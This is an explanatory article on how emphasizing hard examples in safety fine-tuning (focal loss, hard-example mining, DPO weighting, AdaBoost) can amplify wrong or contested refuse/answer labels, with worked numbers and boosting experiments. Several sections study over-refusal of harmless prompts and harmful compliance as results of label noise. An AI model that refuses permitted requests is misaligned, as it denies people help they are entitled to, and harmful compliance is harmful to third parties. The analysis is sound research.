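# Risks of emphasizing hard examples when safety labels are noisy

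## What are hard examples, safety labels and label noise?

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It relies on safety labels, which are recorded judgments that a prompt or response is harmful or harmless, or that one response is safer than another. Some of these labels are wrong, and such errors are called label noise. A hard example is one on which the model's current output disagrees with the label, or on which the model often fails. Several training methods give hard examples extra influence, on the reasoning that a model can learn the most from the examples it handles worst. But when the model disagrees with a label because the label is wrong, these methods give extra influence to the error.

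In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic imagines 1,000 users asking which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. A few may mean harm, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic concludes that it is probably fine to tell people what not to mix and why. Suppose one of these users is a teacher preparing a lesson on laboratory safety, and an annotator has labeled the question "refuse."

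### How a label becomes training

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of safety training, each prompt comes with a response for the model to imitate. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reproduced a standard recipe with 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers plus 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. Refusals made up only about 5% of the data, but they were enough for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to respond safely to more than 90% of harmful test prompts. The data don't state a rule for when to refuse, so the model has to infer one from the pairs. If the teacher's question is among the thousand harmful prompts, training pushes the model to refuse it just as it would a request for a nerve agent.

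Developers also train on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. In a mislabeled pair for the teacher's question, "I can't help with that" would be marked as preferred and a sensible explanation as rejected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses such pairs to fit a reward model, which scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without fitting a reward model.

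The labels in these pairs do not always mean what a safety trainer assumes. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found this problem in two popular public collections. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" marks only the safer of two responses, and often both are harmful. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" reflects lower helpfulness, so the rejected response is frequently the safer one. Labels on single items have a similar weakness. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that many safety datasets have only one yes-or-no label for a prompt and its response, and that annotators asked to judge the response may judge the whole exchange instead. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found only weak agreement between labels on prompts and labels on exchanges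 across 41,944 prompt–response pairs, mostly because malicious prompts often received safe responses. A "harmful" label next to the teacher's question could therefore refer to the question or to an earlier model's careless answer.

### Cross-entropy and the recorded label

Both kinds of training usually minimize the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 3.0 when p is 0.05, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. When the target is a written refusal, the loss is the sum of −log p over each successive piece of text. Training raises p whether or not the recorded label is correct.

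In DPO, p is the model's implied probability that the preferred response beats the rejected one:

p = σ(β(a − b))

Here a is the log probability of the preferred response under the model being trained minus its log probability under a frozen reference model, and b is the same difference for the rejected response. β is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The reference is normally the starting model, so at the first step a and b are both zero, p is 0.5, and every pair has the same loss.

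Studies of preference data therefore need another way to measure hardness. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) train models on one half of the data and record the loss on the other half. Kumar and colleagues let the model answer each prompt before safety training and check whether its answer is closer in meaning to the safe response or the unsafe one. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) work with prompts that have no paired responses. For each, they sample 64 responses from the model and calculate the share that a panel of three automated judges labels harmful. These measures may pick out different examples, so the meaning of "hard" depends on how each study measures it.

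### Four reasons an example can be hard

A model may give the recorded label a probability of 0.05 on several chemistry prompts. The loss is then 3.0 on each, but the reasons can be quite different.

**Some hard examples are rare but correctly labeled.** A teacher finds an old bottle of picric acid, which can explode when dry, in a school storeroom and asks how to have it removed. The label "answer" is correct, but the training set may contain only one such prompt and hundreds of others that name an explosive and are labeled "refuse". More examples of the same kind would remove the difficulty. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) uses this to distinguish unusual examples from those with corrupted labels, since additional data reduce the error only on the unusual ones.

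**Some examples are hard because they exceed the model's capacity.** Suppose a request names a chemical weapon only by its registry number. "Refuse" is the right label, but a model that cannot connect the number to the substance has no basis for refusing. Even current models make such connections inconsistently. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, found that replacing structural codes with registry numbers lowered refusals for chemical-warfare agents by about 7 percentage points, averaged across models, and raised them for anti-doping compounds by about 15. Gao and colleagues, who studied general preference data rather than safety data, argue that their most difficult pairs were hard because the models lacked capacity, since larger models could benefit from a larger share of those pairs.

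**The example's label is wrong.** This is the case for the teacher's question, which is marked "refuse" under a policy that allows safety information. The model gives that label a low p because it strongly, and correctly, favors answering.

**Its label is contested.** If the question and label stay the same but there is no settled policy, careful people will disagree about the answer, and no single label is correct. Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes of disagreement among annotators. Operational failure means that someone misunderstood the task or did it badly, which better training and quality control can reduce. Policy ambiguity means that the written rules leave room for interpretation and need to be rewritten. Value pluralism means that annotators hold different views of harm, which calls for deliberation about whose views count. Only operational failure clearly yields wrong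 labels, but a majority vote, the usual remedy, treats all three alike. Oesterling and colleagues concede that ambiguity and pluralism are often hard to tell apart.

A label can also become wrong when the policy behind it changes. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe such a change at OpenAI. Under the older policy on illicit behavior, a model refused any prompt that sought, or too closely resembled, advice for wrongdoing. Under the newer policy, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. "Refuse" was a defensible label for the teacher's question under the older rule and is probably a mistake under the newer one. The newer policy also allows a middle course, a general answer without operational detail, which a binary label cannot record. This middle course matters when the task stays the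 same and only the apparent intent changes, and *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently in such cases.

### Why the loss does not reveal the reason

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, tested whether the loss distinguishes hard examples from mislabeled ones. They took an image dataset with 200 classes and gave each class one of five levels of difficulty and one of five levels of label noise. They made classes harder by leaving fewer examples, making the examples more varied, or altering images so that they lay closer to the boundary with another class. At the highest noise level, they replaced each label at random with a probability of 0.4. The loss rose with difficulty under all three methods, and it also rose with noise. *Alleviating Noisy-label Effects in Image Classification via Probability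 Transition Matrix* (2021) found that hard and mislabeled images had nearly the same loss, around 1.5 on one dataset and 1.7 on the other.

The central problem is that giving high-loss examples more weight reinforces both the lesson of the picric acid question and the error on the household chemicals, while discarding them removes both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, described separating unusual examples from noise as something the field had yet to confront.

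Separating mislabeled examples from hard ones takes information beyond the loss. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of a dataset, continued training on the other half, and tracked which of the original labels it forgot. The network forgot mislabeled examples first and rare ones slowly, and it retained complex ones. The experiments used images and film reviews, which have correct labels. When people disagree about whether a model should refuse a request, there is no correct label to recover, so the method's success on mislabeled images is weak evidence that it would work on those cases.

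### Random and systematic noise

Suppose annotators mislabel a random one in ten harmless chemistry questions as "refuse". A model that learns the general pattern gives "answer" a probability of about 0.9 on harmless chemistry questions, so the wrong "refuse" labels have a loss of about 2.3 and stand out as hard.

Suppose instead that annotators mark every prompt containing the words "dangerous gas" as harmful. The noise is now systematic, and few if any similar prompts have correct labels to counteract it. If the model initially answers these prompts, all the mislabeled ones are hard examples, and giving them extra weight teaches the false rule faster. Once the model has learned the rule, their loss falls, and a similar prompt that someone labeled correctly has high loss instead. A search for label errors among the hardest examples may therefore find random errors but miss the systematic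 one.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument in general form for preference labels. Independent errors centered on a stable judgment average out as a developer collects more labels, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, whatever its cause. They hypothesize that stress among annotators produces such a shift and propose a way to test this, but they have not yet measured it.

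### Wrong refusals and wrong answers

A safety label can err in two directions. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, call the resulting behaviors unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. In their labeling system, a language model records a few attributes of each prompt, and fixed rules use these to label each response. Changing one attribute can reverse the labels. The teacher's question has a sensitive topic (chemistry) and an explicit teaching purpose. If the language model also records that the question doesn't ask how to produce anything, the rules label a refusal unjustified and an answer helpful. If it interprets "make a dangerous gas" as a request for a method, the rules label the refusal justified and the answer harmful compliance. If the question neither mentioned teaching nor asked for a method, no rule would apply and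 the system would give no label.

A wrong "refuse" label also harms the model's responses to similar prompts. Lu and colleagues show that training on one prompt changes the model's behavior on another roughly in proportion to how similar the model's internal gradients are for the two prompts. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), have gradients very similar to those of harmful prompts. In their reproduction of the standard recipe, models refused more than 20% of such harmless prompts, even though the refusals in the training data answered prompts meant to be harmful. Mislabeled refusals would add to that over-refusal. This hurts the teacher, who gets no safety information, and everyone with a similar question. Anthropic's constitution warns against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

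A wrong "answer" label does the opposite. If an annotator marks a request for step-by-step instructions for making toxic gas as harmless, training makes the model more willing to supply them. A single user can then do serious harm to other people, and the same constitution says some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one requester in a million would misuse them. Wrong "answer" labels are therefore worse per case, though not necessarily in total. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) also found that adding general compliance data reduced over-refusal but modestly increased unsafe responses.

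Which label errors look hard depends on the starting model. A model that answers nearly everything will have a high loss on requests wrongly labeled for refusal. A cautious model will have a high loss on harmful requests wrongly labeled as safe to answer, and weighting examples by hardness would then push it towards harmful compliance.

### What would count as evidence

Hardness weighting is any method that gives hard examples more influence. The question is whether it makes a safety-tuned model overfit to wrong or contested refusals, which means learning the particular errors in the labels at the expense of the rule behind the correct ones.

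A direct test would begin with safety data whose labels several people have checked. The experimenters would flip a known share of the labels, at random in some runs and for one kind of request in others. They would train the same model with and without hardness weighting, then measure over-refusal and attack success rate on prompts with trustworthy labels. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful response. If the gap between the two training methods widened as more labels were flipped, that would be strong evidence that hardness weighting changes how much label noise affects the model. A gap that was present with no flipped labels would need another explanation.

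Gupta and colleagues carry out part of this design. They compare training on the hardest half of a pool of prompts with training on a random half, keeping the target response for each prompt the same. They then test the results on adversarially framed benign prompts, which look like attempts to defeat safety training but ask for something harmless. Because they do not vary the number of wrong labels, their comparison can reveal harm from selecting hard prompts but cannot show that label errors caused it. Experiments on images or general preference data can establish that the mechanism exists, but the size of its effect in safety data must still be inferred. Contested labels need a different measure, because scoring a model against one answer key treats one side of the dispute as correct. A fair test would report how often the model refuses under each competing policy.

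## How does weighting by difficulty shift training towards wrong labels?

Training adjusts a model in small steps. Each example contributes to a step through its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would lower the loss on that example. In a simple case, the choice between refusing and answering depends on a single number, the logit, which the sigmoid function converts into the probability p of the recorded label. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logit has size 1 − p. The gradient is therefore 0.05 in size for an example at p = 0.95 and 0.95 for one at p = 0.05, which is nineteen times as large.

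Ordinary training already favors the examples a model gets wrong. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025), this makes standard losses sensitive to label errors, because the penalty is large when the model is confident and the label disagrees. The loss can grow without limit, but the pull on the logit never exceeds 1. Weighting by difficulty changes how this pull is divided among examples.

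### Highest-loss selection and focal loss

Hard-example mining gives each example a weight of one or zero:

w = 1 if L ≥ Q(τ), and w = 0 otherwise

Here L is the example's loss, and Q(τ) is the loss below which a share τ of the examples fall. Setting τ to 0.9 keeps the hardest tenth of the examples. Gao and colleagues use this cutoff to define a difficult preference pair. Another score can be used instead of the loss, such as the share of harmful responses, which Gupta and colleagues measure.

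Hard-example mining keeps high-loss examples, but there is a mathematical justification for keeping low-loss ones instead. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training on noisy preference data, considers how to choose both a model and a fixed number of training examples so that the total loss is as small as possible. It proves that the best choice keeps the examples with the lowest losses.

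Focal loss keeps every example but shrinks the loss on the easy ones:

L = −(1 − p)^g log p

The logarithm is natural, and the developer sets the constant g. With g = 0, the loss is cross-entropy. The usual setting is g = 2, where an example at p = 0.95 keeps 0.25% of its cross-entropy loss and one at p = 0.05 keeps about 90%.

The factor (1 − p)^g also changes as p changes, so the gradient needs a second term. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, show that the focal gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

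F(p) = (1 − p)^g − g p (1 − p)^(g−1) log p

For g = 2, F peaks at about 1.22 near p = 0.1, drops below 1 at about p = 0.3, and is only 0.007 at p = 0.95. Focal loss therefore increases a hard example's gradient by at most about a fifth. Nearly all of its effect comes from shrinking the gradients of easy examples.

Other methods also emphasize hard examples. The boosting algorithm AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example after every round, and a reinforcement learning system can sample prompts more often if the model fails on them.

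### The weight inside DPO

Nobody has to add hardness weighting to DPO, because the method contains some already. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call βa and βb, the two terms in the DPO formula given earlier, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient for each preference pair then carries the weight

σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the preferred response)

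The margin is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. A pair with a margin of −3, which the model ranks opposite to the label, gets a weight of σ(3) = 0.95, while a pair with a margin of +3 gets σ(−3) = 0.05. As with single labels, the weight equals 1 − p.

At the first step every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, including the teacher's mislabeled pair, which marks the refusal as preferred. As the model trains on correctly labeled pairs, it becomes more likely to explain household safety, so the margins of those pairs rise and their weights fall. The margin of the teacher's pair drops below zero and its weight rises. The better the model learns the rule, the more weight training gives to the one pair that contradicts it. Liang and colleagues warn that DPO's weighting can amplify the error when a label is wrong.

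Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the language model degenerate. A gentler change is to reduce the influence of misranked pairs, as *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does.

How far the weights spread in practice depends on β and the length of training. Gao and colleagues train for one pass over the data with β = 0.01, so a and b must differ by 300 to produce a margin of 3. They count a pair as learned once its margin stays above 0.4, where its weight is still 0.40. In a run like that, many pairs may keep weights fairly close to one half, in which case the contrast between 0.95 and 0.05 overstates the typical difference.

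### An invented set of 10,000 prompts

The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. A safety dataset has 10,000 prompts, each labeled "refuse" or "answer". Of these, 8,400 are easy and correctly labeled, and the model gives their labels a probability of 0.95. Another 1,000 are hard and correctly labeled, and the model gives their labels a probability of 0.3. The remaining 600 are mislabeled, and the model gives their labels a probability of 0.05 because it gives the right label most of the probability.

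For a mislabeled prompt, the cross-entropy pull is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. For focal loss with g = 2, the factor is F(0.05) = 0.95² − 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × log 0.05 = 0.9025 + 0.2846 = 1.187. The focal loss pull is therefore 1.187 × 0.95 = 1.128. The same calculations give the pulls for the other groups.

| Group | Prompts | p | Cross-entropy pull, each | Cross-entropy pull, total | Focal pull, each | Focal pull, total |
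|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct | 8,400 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 420 | 0.0004 | 3 |
| Hard, correct | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 700 | 0.697 | 697 |
| Mislabeled | 600 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 570 | 1.128 | 677 |
| All | 10,000 | | | 1,690 | | 1,377 |

The mislabeled prompts are 6% of the data but supply about 34% (570/1,690) of the summed gradient magnitude under cross-entropy and about 49% (677/1,377) under focal loss. The share rises mostly because the total in the first row falls from 420 to 3. Some training code treats (1 − p)² as a fixed weight, which drops the second term of F and raises the mislabeled share to about 60%.

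Selecting only the hardest prompts concentrates the errors further. The hardest tenth contains all 600 mislabeled prompts, whose loss is 3.0, and 400 of the hard correct ones, whose loss is 1.2, so 60% of its labels are wrong. With a looser cutoff that keeps the hardest half, 600 of 5,000 labels are wrong, or 12%. The errors also have less influence when fewer labels are wrong to begin with. With 100 mislabeled prompts and 8,900 easy ones, the errors supply about 8% of the pull under cross-entropy and 14% under focal loss, and make up 10% of the hardest tenth.

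These totals don't show the direction in which the labels push the model. Suppose all 600 mislabeled prompts are harmless ones marked "refuse", and half of each correctly labeled group are harmless prompts marked "answer". Under cross-entropy, the wrong labels push towards slightly more refusal on every harmless prompt with a strength of 570, and the correct labels push against it with 210 + 350 = 560, so the two nearly cancel. Under focal loss, the wrong labels push with 677 and the correct ones with 350. In the hardest tenth, if half of the 400 correctly labeled prompts are harmless, the strengths are 570 and 140. The model would drift towards over-refusal under both kinds of hardness weighting and hardly at all without them. A real network can tell many harmless prompts apart, so it would not shift them all equally, but a few hundred wrong refusals could affect thousands of other prompts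 in this way.

It also follows that a strong push from a wrong label does limited harm if the correct labels can offset it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) relies on this. On each flipped pair, its loss pushes the model in the wrong direction even more strongly than plain DPO does. But it also adds weight to the pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and adds more when flips are more likely. Hardness weighting would give those pairs little or no weight.

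### How the share of wrong labels grows during training

The example of 10,000 prompts shows only one point in training. If p were 0.5 for every prompt, all prompts would have equal influence, and the mislabeled ones would account for 6% of the total under either loss. Their share grows during training because the model learns the correctly labeled prompts first.

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes this change in image classifiers. Early on, correct and incorrect labels produce gradients of similar size, so the correct majority dominates. As the network fits the correct labels, their gradients shrink, and the gradients from mislabeled examples come to dominate. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a similar result for a simple image model, a two-layer convolutional network. In the first stage, the network fits all the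 correctly labeled examples but not the mislabeled ones, and learns features that work on new data. In the second, it memorizes the mislabeled examples and performs worse on new data. The theory supports stopping training before the second stage.

Focal loss should make the second stage start earlier. Once a correctly labeled example reaches p = 0.8, its pull under focal loss with g = 2 is about a ninth of its pull under cross-entropy, while a wrong label at p = 0.05 pulls harder than it does under cross-entropy. This is an inference from the formula, and neither work is about focal loss. The effect may matter more for safety fine-tuning than for image classifiers trained from scratch. A pretrained chat model that already answers most harmless questions starts with high p on the correct labels and low p on wrong refusals, so it may begin close to the moment shown in the table.

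### When the wrong labels are easy

The errors described so far are hard because the model has already learned to predict the correct label, but systematic errors can behave differently. *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) studied image datasets in which most examples of some subclass, such as one variety of object within a broader category, are mislabeled. Networks memorized these errors early in training, when they would normally have been learning from correct labels, so stopping early did not help.

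The wrong labels that a model learns early can reduce its accuracy the most. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) mislabeled 20,000 of 50,000 small images, with errors that depended on each image's appearance. They sorted the mislabeled images into five groups of 4,000 by how early a network learned the wrong label, then trained new networks on each group combined with the 30,000 clean images. Every training set had the same error rate, about 12%, but the earliest-learned group reduced accuracy the most. Images in this group tended to resemble their wrong class; a typical example is an airplane against a background of sea, labeled "ship". Even a network first trained only on clean images learned this group fastest.

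The safety counterpart would be a harmless question that looks like a harmful one and is labeled "refuse". The analogy is close, but the experiments used only images. Hardness weighting gives such an example less weight once the model has learned its wrong label, but by then the wrong pattern may already have affected what the model learned from the rest of the data.

Annotators might wrongly mark 90 of the harmless "dangerous gas" prompts "refuse" and correctly mark the other 10 "answer". If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, cross-entropy leads it to give refusal a probability of 0.90 on all 100. Each wrong label then has a pull of 0.10 and each correct one a pull of 0.90, so the hardest tenth of the set is made up entirely of the 10 correctly labeled prompts.

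In this case, hardness weighting would help, and discarding high-loss examples would leave only errors. Among prompts that a model treats alike, hardness weighting gives more influence to whichever label is in the minority. The minority labels are mostly wrong when errors are random, but mostly right when annotators have consistently applied a bad rule. A real safety dataset may contain both kinds of error, so the same weighting could help the model learn correctly labeled exceptions to a bad rule on household chemicals while amplifying random errors elsewhere. If annotators applied the bad rule without exception, there are no minority labels to amplify.

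### Contested labels

Contested examples don't become easy the way other examples do, because no single prediction fits all their labels. Suppose annotators disagree about a group of similar prompts, so that 70% of the labels are "refuse" and 30% are "answer". If the model predicts the same probability of refusal for the whole group, cross-entropy is lowest when that probability is 0.70. At that point, out of every 100 labels, the 70 "refuse" labels each pull the prediction up with a strength of 0.30, and the 30 "answer" labels each pull it down with a strength of 0.70. Both sides total 21, so the prediction stops moving.

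The individual pulls remain, though, averaging 0.42 per label. If 500 labels in a dataset of 10,000 are contested in this way, and the model has learned the others to p = 0.99, the contested 5% supply 210 of the 305 units of summed gradient magnitude, or 69%. These pulls cancel on average, but a training batch may contain more of one side than the other, and a large model can reduce the loss further by memorizing which wording got which label. It would then refuse or answer based on incidental differences in phrasing. Focal loss removes nearly all the pull of the labels the model has already learned, so almost all the remaining pull comes from the contested ones.

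Preference pairs have a similar problem. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO is prone to overfit mislabeled pairs and then make strong updates on inherently ambiguous ones. The loss is a poor guide to which pairs are mislabeled and which are ambiguous. Liang and colleagues calculate that if annotators would prefer the better response only 60% of the time, and 30% of labels are flipped at random, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a clean pair has a lower loss than a flipped one. Random flips also look like disagreement among annotators. By their formula, DPO learns to predict 0.74 both for an 80–20 split with a tenth of the labels flipped and for a true 74–26 split. If a developer has recorded how annotators split, training can use that information directly. The method in *Geometric-Averaged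 Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) leaves the gradient almost unchanged for a 95–5 split and makes it small for a 55–45 one.

### Focal loss makes the model less certain

Focal loss also changes the prediction at which the two sides balance. When the predicted probability of refusal is 0.70, the 70 "refuse" labels are fairly easy and the 30 "answer" labels are hard. With g = 2, the total pull of the "refuse" labels drops from 21 to about 5, while that of the "answer" labels stays at about 21. The prediction therefore moves towards the minority label and balances at about 0.58, where each side's total pull is about 13.

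Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove the general result. A loss is strictly proper if the only way to minimize it is to predict the true probabilities. Cross-entropy has this property, and focal loss lacks it for any g above zero. With two classes, the best prediction under focal loss is always less confident than the truth, except when the truth is 0, 0.5 or 1. They also give a formula for recovering the true probability. Where q is the model's prediction for refusal and F is the factor above, the true probability is

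[q / F(q)] / [q / F(q) + (1 − q) / F(1 − q)]

Putting in q = 0.58 and g = 2 gives 0.70.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that minimizing focal loss still puts the most probable class first, so a model that always takes its most likely option would refuse at 0.58 just as it would at 0.70. But chat models usually sample their responses, so the probability itself matters. If a random 10% of the labels on a group of harmful prompts are wrongly marked "answer", the best prediction for refusal is 0.90 under cross-entropy and about 0.69 under focal loss with g = 2, so the chance of a harmful answer rises from 10% to 31%. Someone who sampled five independent responses would get at least one harmful answer 41% of the time under cross-entropy and 84% of the time under focal loss. The same shift would be an improvement for the "dangerous gas" prompts, where the 10% are the labels that annotators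 got right.

Real networks complicate this result, because they tend to be overconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues found that focal loss often corrected this. On one 100-class image task, focal loss with g = 3 reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy from 17.5% to 5.1%. But when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which is the most like choosing between refusing and answering, the gap grew from 7.4% to 16.1%. The best correction afterwards was to make the network's predictions sharper, which is how underconfidence is corrected. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that focal loss works well when its underconfidence cancels a network's overconfidence. They found that cross-entropy was better calibrated on most of 30 further datasets.

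The prediction of 0.58 also assumes that the model treats the contested prompts alike. If each prompt has one recorded label and the network can memorize the labels, both losses are lowest when the network gives every recorded label, including the wrong ones, a probability of 1.

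## What did boosting show when labels were wrong?

The calculations above predict that emphasizing hard examples helps when labels are clean and hurts when they are noisy. Researchers first tested this on boosting, a family of methods from the 1990s that combine many weak classifiers, each somewhat better than guessing, into one accurate classifier. Each new classifier trains mostly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

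### How AdaBoost works

Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, which they had introduced in 1995. Every example starts with the same weight, and the weights sum to 1. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Train a weak classifier, such as a small decision tree, on the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. The total is its weighted error, e.
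3. Multiply the weights of those examples by (1 − e)/e, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.

After training, the classifiers vote on each new example. The vote of a classifier with weighted training error e counts for ½ log((1 − e)/e), so more accurate classifiers have more influence.

Suppose a training set has 100 chemistry questions, and the only wrong label is the "refuse" on the teacher's question. Every weak classifier learns the general pattern and predicts "answer" for that question, which AdaBoost counts as a mistake. With invented values for the weighted error, the weights change as follows.

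| Round | Weighted error | Mislabeled question's weight after the round | Weight of a question that every classifier gets right | Classifier's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0% | 1.00% | |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.5% | 0.63% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5.0% | 0.42% | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 8.3% | 0.30% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 11.9% | 0.23% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 14.9% | 0.19% | 0.20 |

After five rounds, the mislabeled question has 78 times the weight of an easy one. AdaBoost's weights grow exponentially with the size of the miss, whereas under cross-entropy the pull of a wrong label can't exceed 1. The voting rule offers some protection, because the later classifiers train on the most distorted weights and have higher errors, which give them smaller votes.

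Freund and Schapire note that AdaBoost can help find mislabeled or "inherently ambiguous" examples, because the examples with the highest weights are often of these kinds. In safety data, those would include contested prompts as well as labeling errors. Freund and Schapire also warn that emphasizing hard examples can reduce accuracy when the data contains many mislabeled or ambiguous ones, and they cite Dietterich's experiments as convincing evidence.

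### Boosting against bagging

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared AdaBoost on 33 learning tasks with two methods that don't emphasize hard examples. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement. Randomization trains every tree on all the data but chooses each split at random from the 20 best candidates. Dietterich built up to 100 trees with AdaBoost and 200 with each of the other methods.

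Without added noise, AdaBoost did best. It was significantly more accurate than a single tree on 17 tasks and never significantly less accurate. Against bagging, it won on 8 tasks, lost on 1 and tied on 24.

Dietterich then replaced a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine of the tasks with wrong ones. The table gives the number of tasks on which the first method was significantly better, significantly worse, or not significantly different.

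| Wrong labels added | AdaBoost vs. single tree | AdaBoost vs. bagging | AdaBoost vs. randomization | Bagging vs. single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 | 4–0–5 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 | 6–0–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 | 5–0–4 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 | 7–0–2 |

With 5% wrong labels, bagging already beat AdaBoost on five of the nine tasks. With 20%, AdaBoost was worse than a single tree on six. Because Dietterich varied only the noise, the reversal is good evidence that wrong labels caused the harm. The individual counts are less certain because Dietterich picked tasks on which at least two of the methods had differed and used a significance test that finds differences too often. He also added the noise before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some test labels were wrong too.

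Dietterich also measured how AdaBoost distributed weight on a dataset where 560 of the 2,800 training labels were wrong. These 20% of the examples soon held half of the total weight, so a mislabeled example had on average four times the weight of a correctly labeled one. The individual trees had error rates near 45%, little better than guessing, and AdaBoost went from the best of the three methods on that dataset to the worst.

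Bagging may have coped better because each random sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, so each wrong label is absent from the training data of many trees. Dietterich proposed this explanation but found it harder to verify than the one for AdaBoost.

### Data built to mislead boosting

The problem also occurs with neural networks. In *Popular Ensemble Methods*, Opitz and Maclin (2011) tested small neural networks and decision trees on 23 datasets. On a letter-recognition task, AdaBoost reduced the error of a single network from 18.0% to 4.6%, while bagging reduced it to 10.5%. On a heart-disease task, AdaBoost raised the error from 18.6% to 21.1%, while bagging lowered it to 17.0%.

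To test whether noise could explain such failures, they corrupted four datasets at rates of 5% to 30%. Bagging's advantage over a single network generally grew with the noise, while boosting's gains were much smaller and sometimes turned into losses. They corrupted the input features as well as the labels, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

Opitz and Maclin tested boosting on artificial datasets with deliberate label errors. They scattered points at random, labeled them according to which side of a flat boundary they fell on, and then mislabeled 20% of the data, with all the errors on one side. The weak classifiers were perceptrons, simple networks that can only draw a flat boundary. A single perceptron could already represent the true rule, so boosting had little room to improve on it but could still add errors. Adding more perceptrons did not increase bagging's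 error, but it could increase boosting's.

Errors in safety data could plausibly be one-sided, since cautious annotators might often mark harmless prompts "refuse" but rarely mark harmful ones "answer". However, Opitz and Maclin chose the mislabeled points at random within one side, while cautious annotators would probably make most of their mistakes on prompts that look dangerous.

### Long and Servedio's theorem

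LogitBoost makes the weights less extreme by replacing AdaBoost's exponential loss with log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score from the vote, positive when the vote agrees with the label and negative when it disagrees. This loss is cross-entropy with p = σ(z), so the same cap on each example's pull applies.

Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that such changes cannot make boosting safe in general. The theorem covers boosters that minimize a convex potential, which is a smooth loss that falls towards zero as z rises and never gets steeper along the way. AdaBoost and LogitBoost both use losses of this kind. For any such loss and any random noise rate strictly between zero and one half, there is a dataset that the booster can learn perfectly from clean labels, but when the labels are noisy, it gets half the examples wrong.

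The dataset has only four examples, each with two features, and the correct label for all of them is positive:

- one "large margin" example at (1, 0)
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ)
- two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ)

Here γ is a small positive number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The booster scores an example with features (x, y) as ux + vy and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Setting v to zero and u to any positive number classifies all four examples correctly.

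With LogitBoost's loss, γ = 0.02 and 10% noise, each example appears nine times with the right label and once with the wrong one. A very large u would move the scores of the three examples near the origin well away from zero, but it would also give the wrongly labeled copy of the large margin example a very large loss. The best compromise is a u of about 2.5, which leaves the other three examples with scores close to zero. The booster can then reduce the total loss further by raising v, which doesn't affect the large margin example. The loss falls at first because the puller's score rises five times as fast as each penalizer's score drops.

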